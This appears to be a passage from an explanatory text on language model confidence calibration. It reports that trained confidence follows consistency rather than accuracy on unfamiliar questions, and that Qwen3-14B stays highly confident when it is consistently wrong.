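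They then compared this trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one answer over the others. Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency on more distant ones. For example, when models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. When a model reliably chose the same wrong option, its trained confidence was often high.

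Training and repeated sampling can fail on the same questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on academic questions with the answer options in different orders. Where a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its accuracy was between 4% and 7%, but every measure of confidence, including those from trained versions, averaged between 65% and 89%. Labelled data can reveal that a task contains such errors, but if the model states the same confidence for them as for right answers, recalibration can only lower its confidence in both together.
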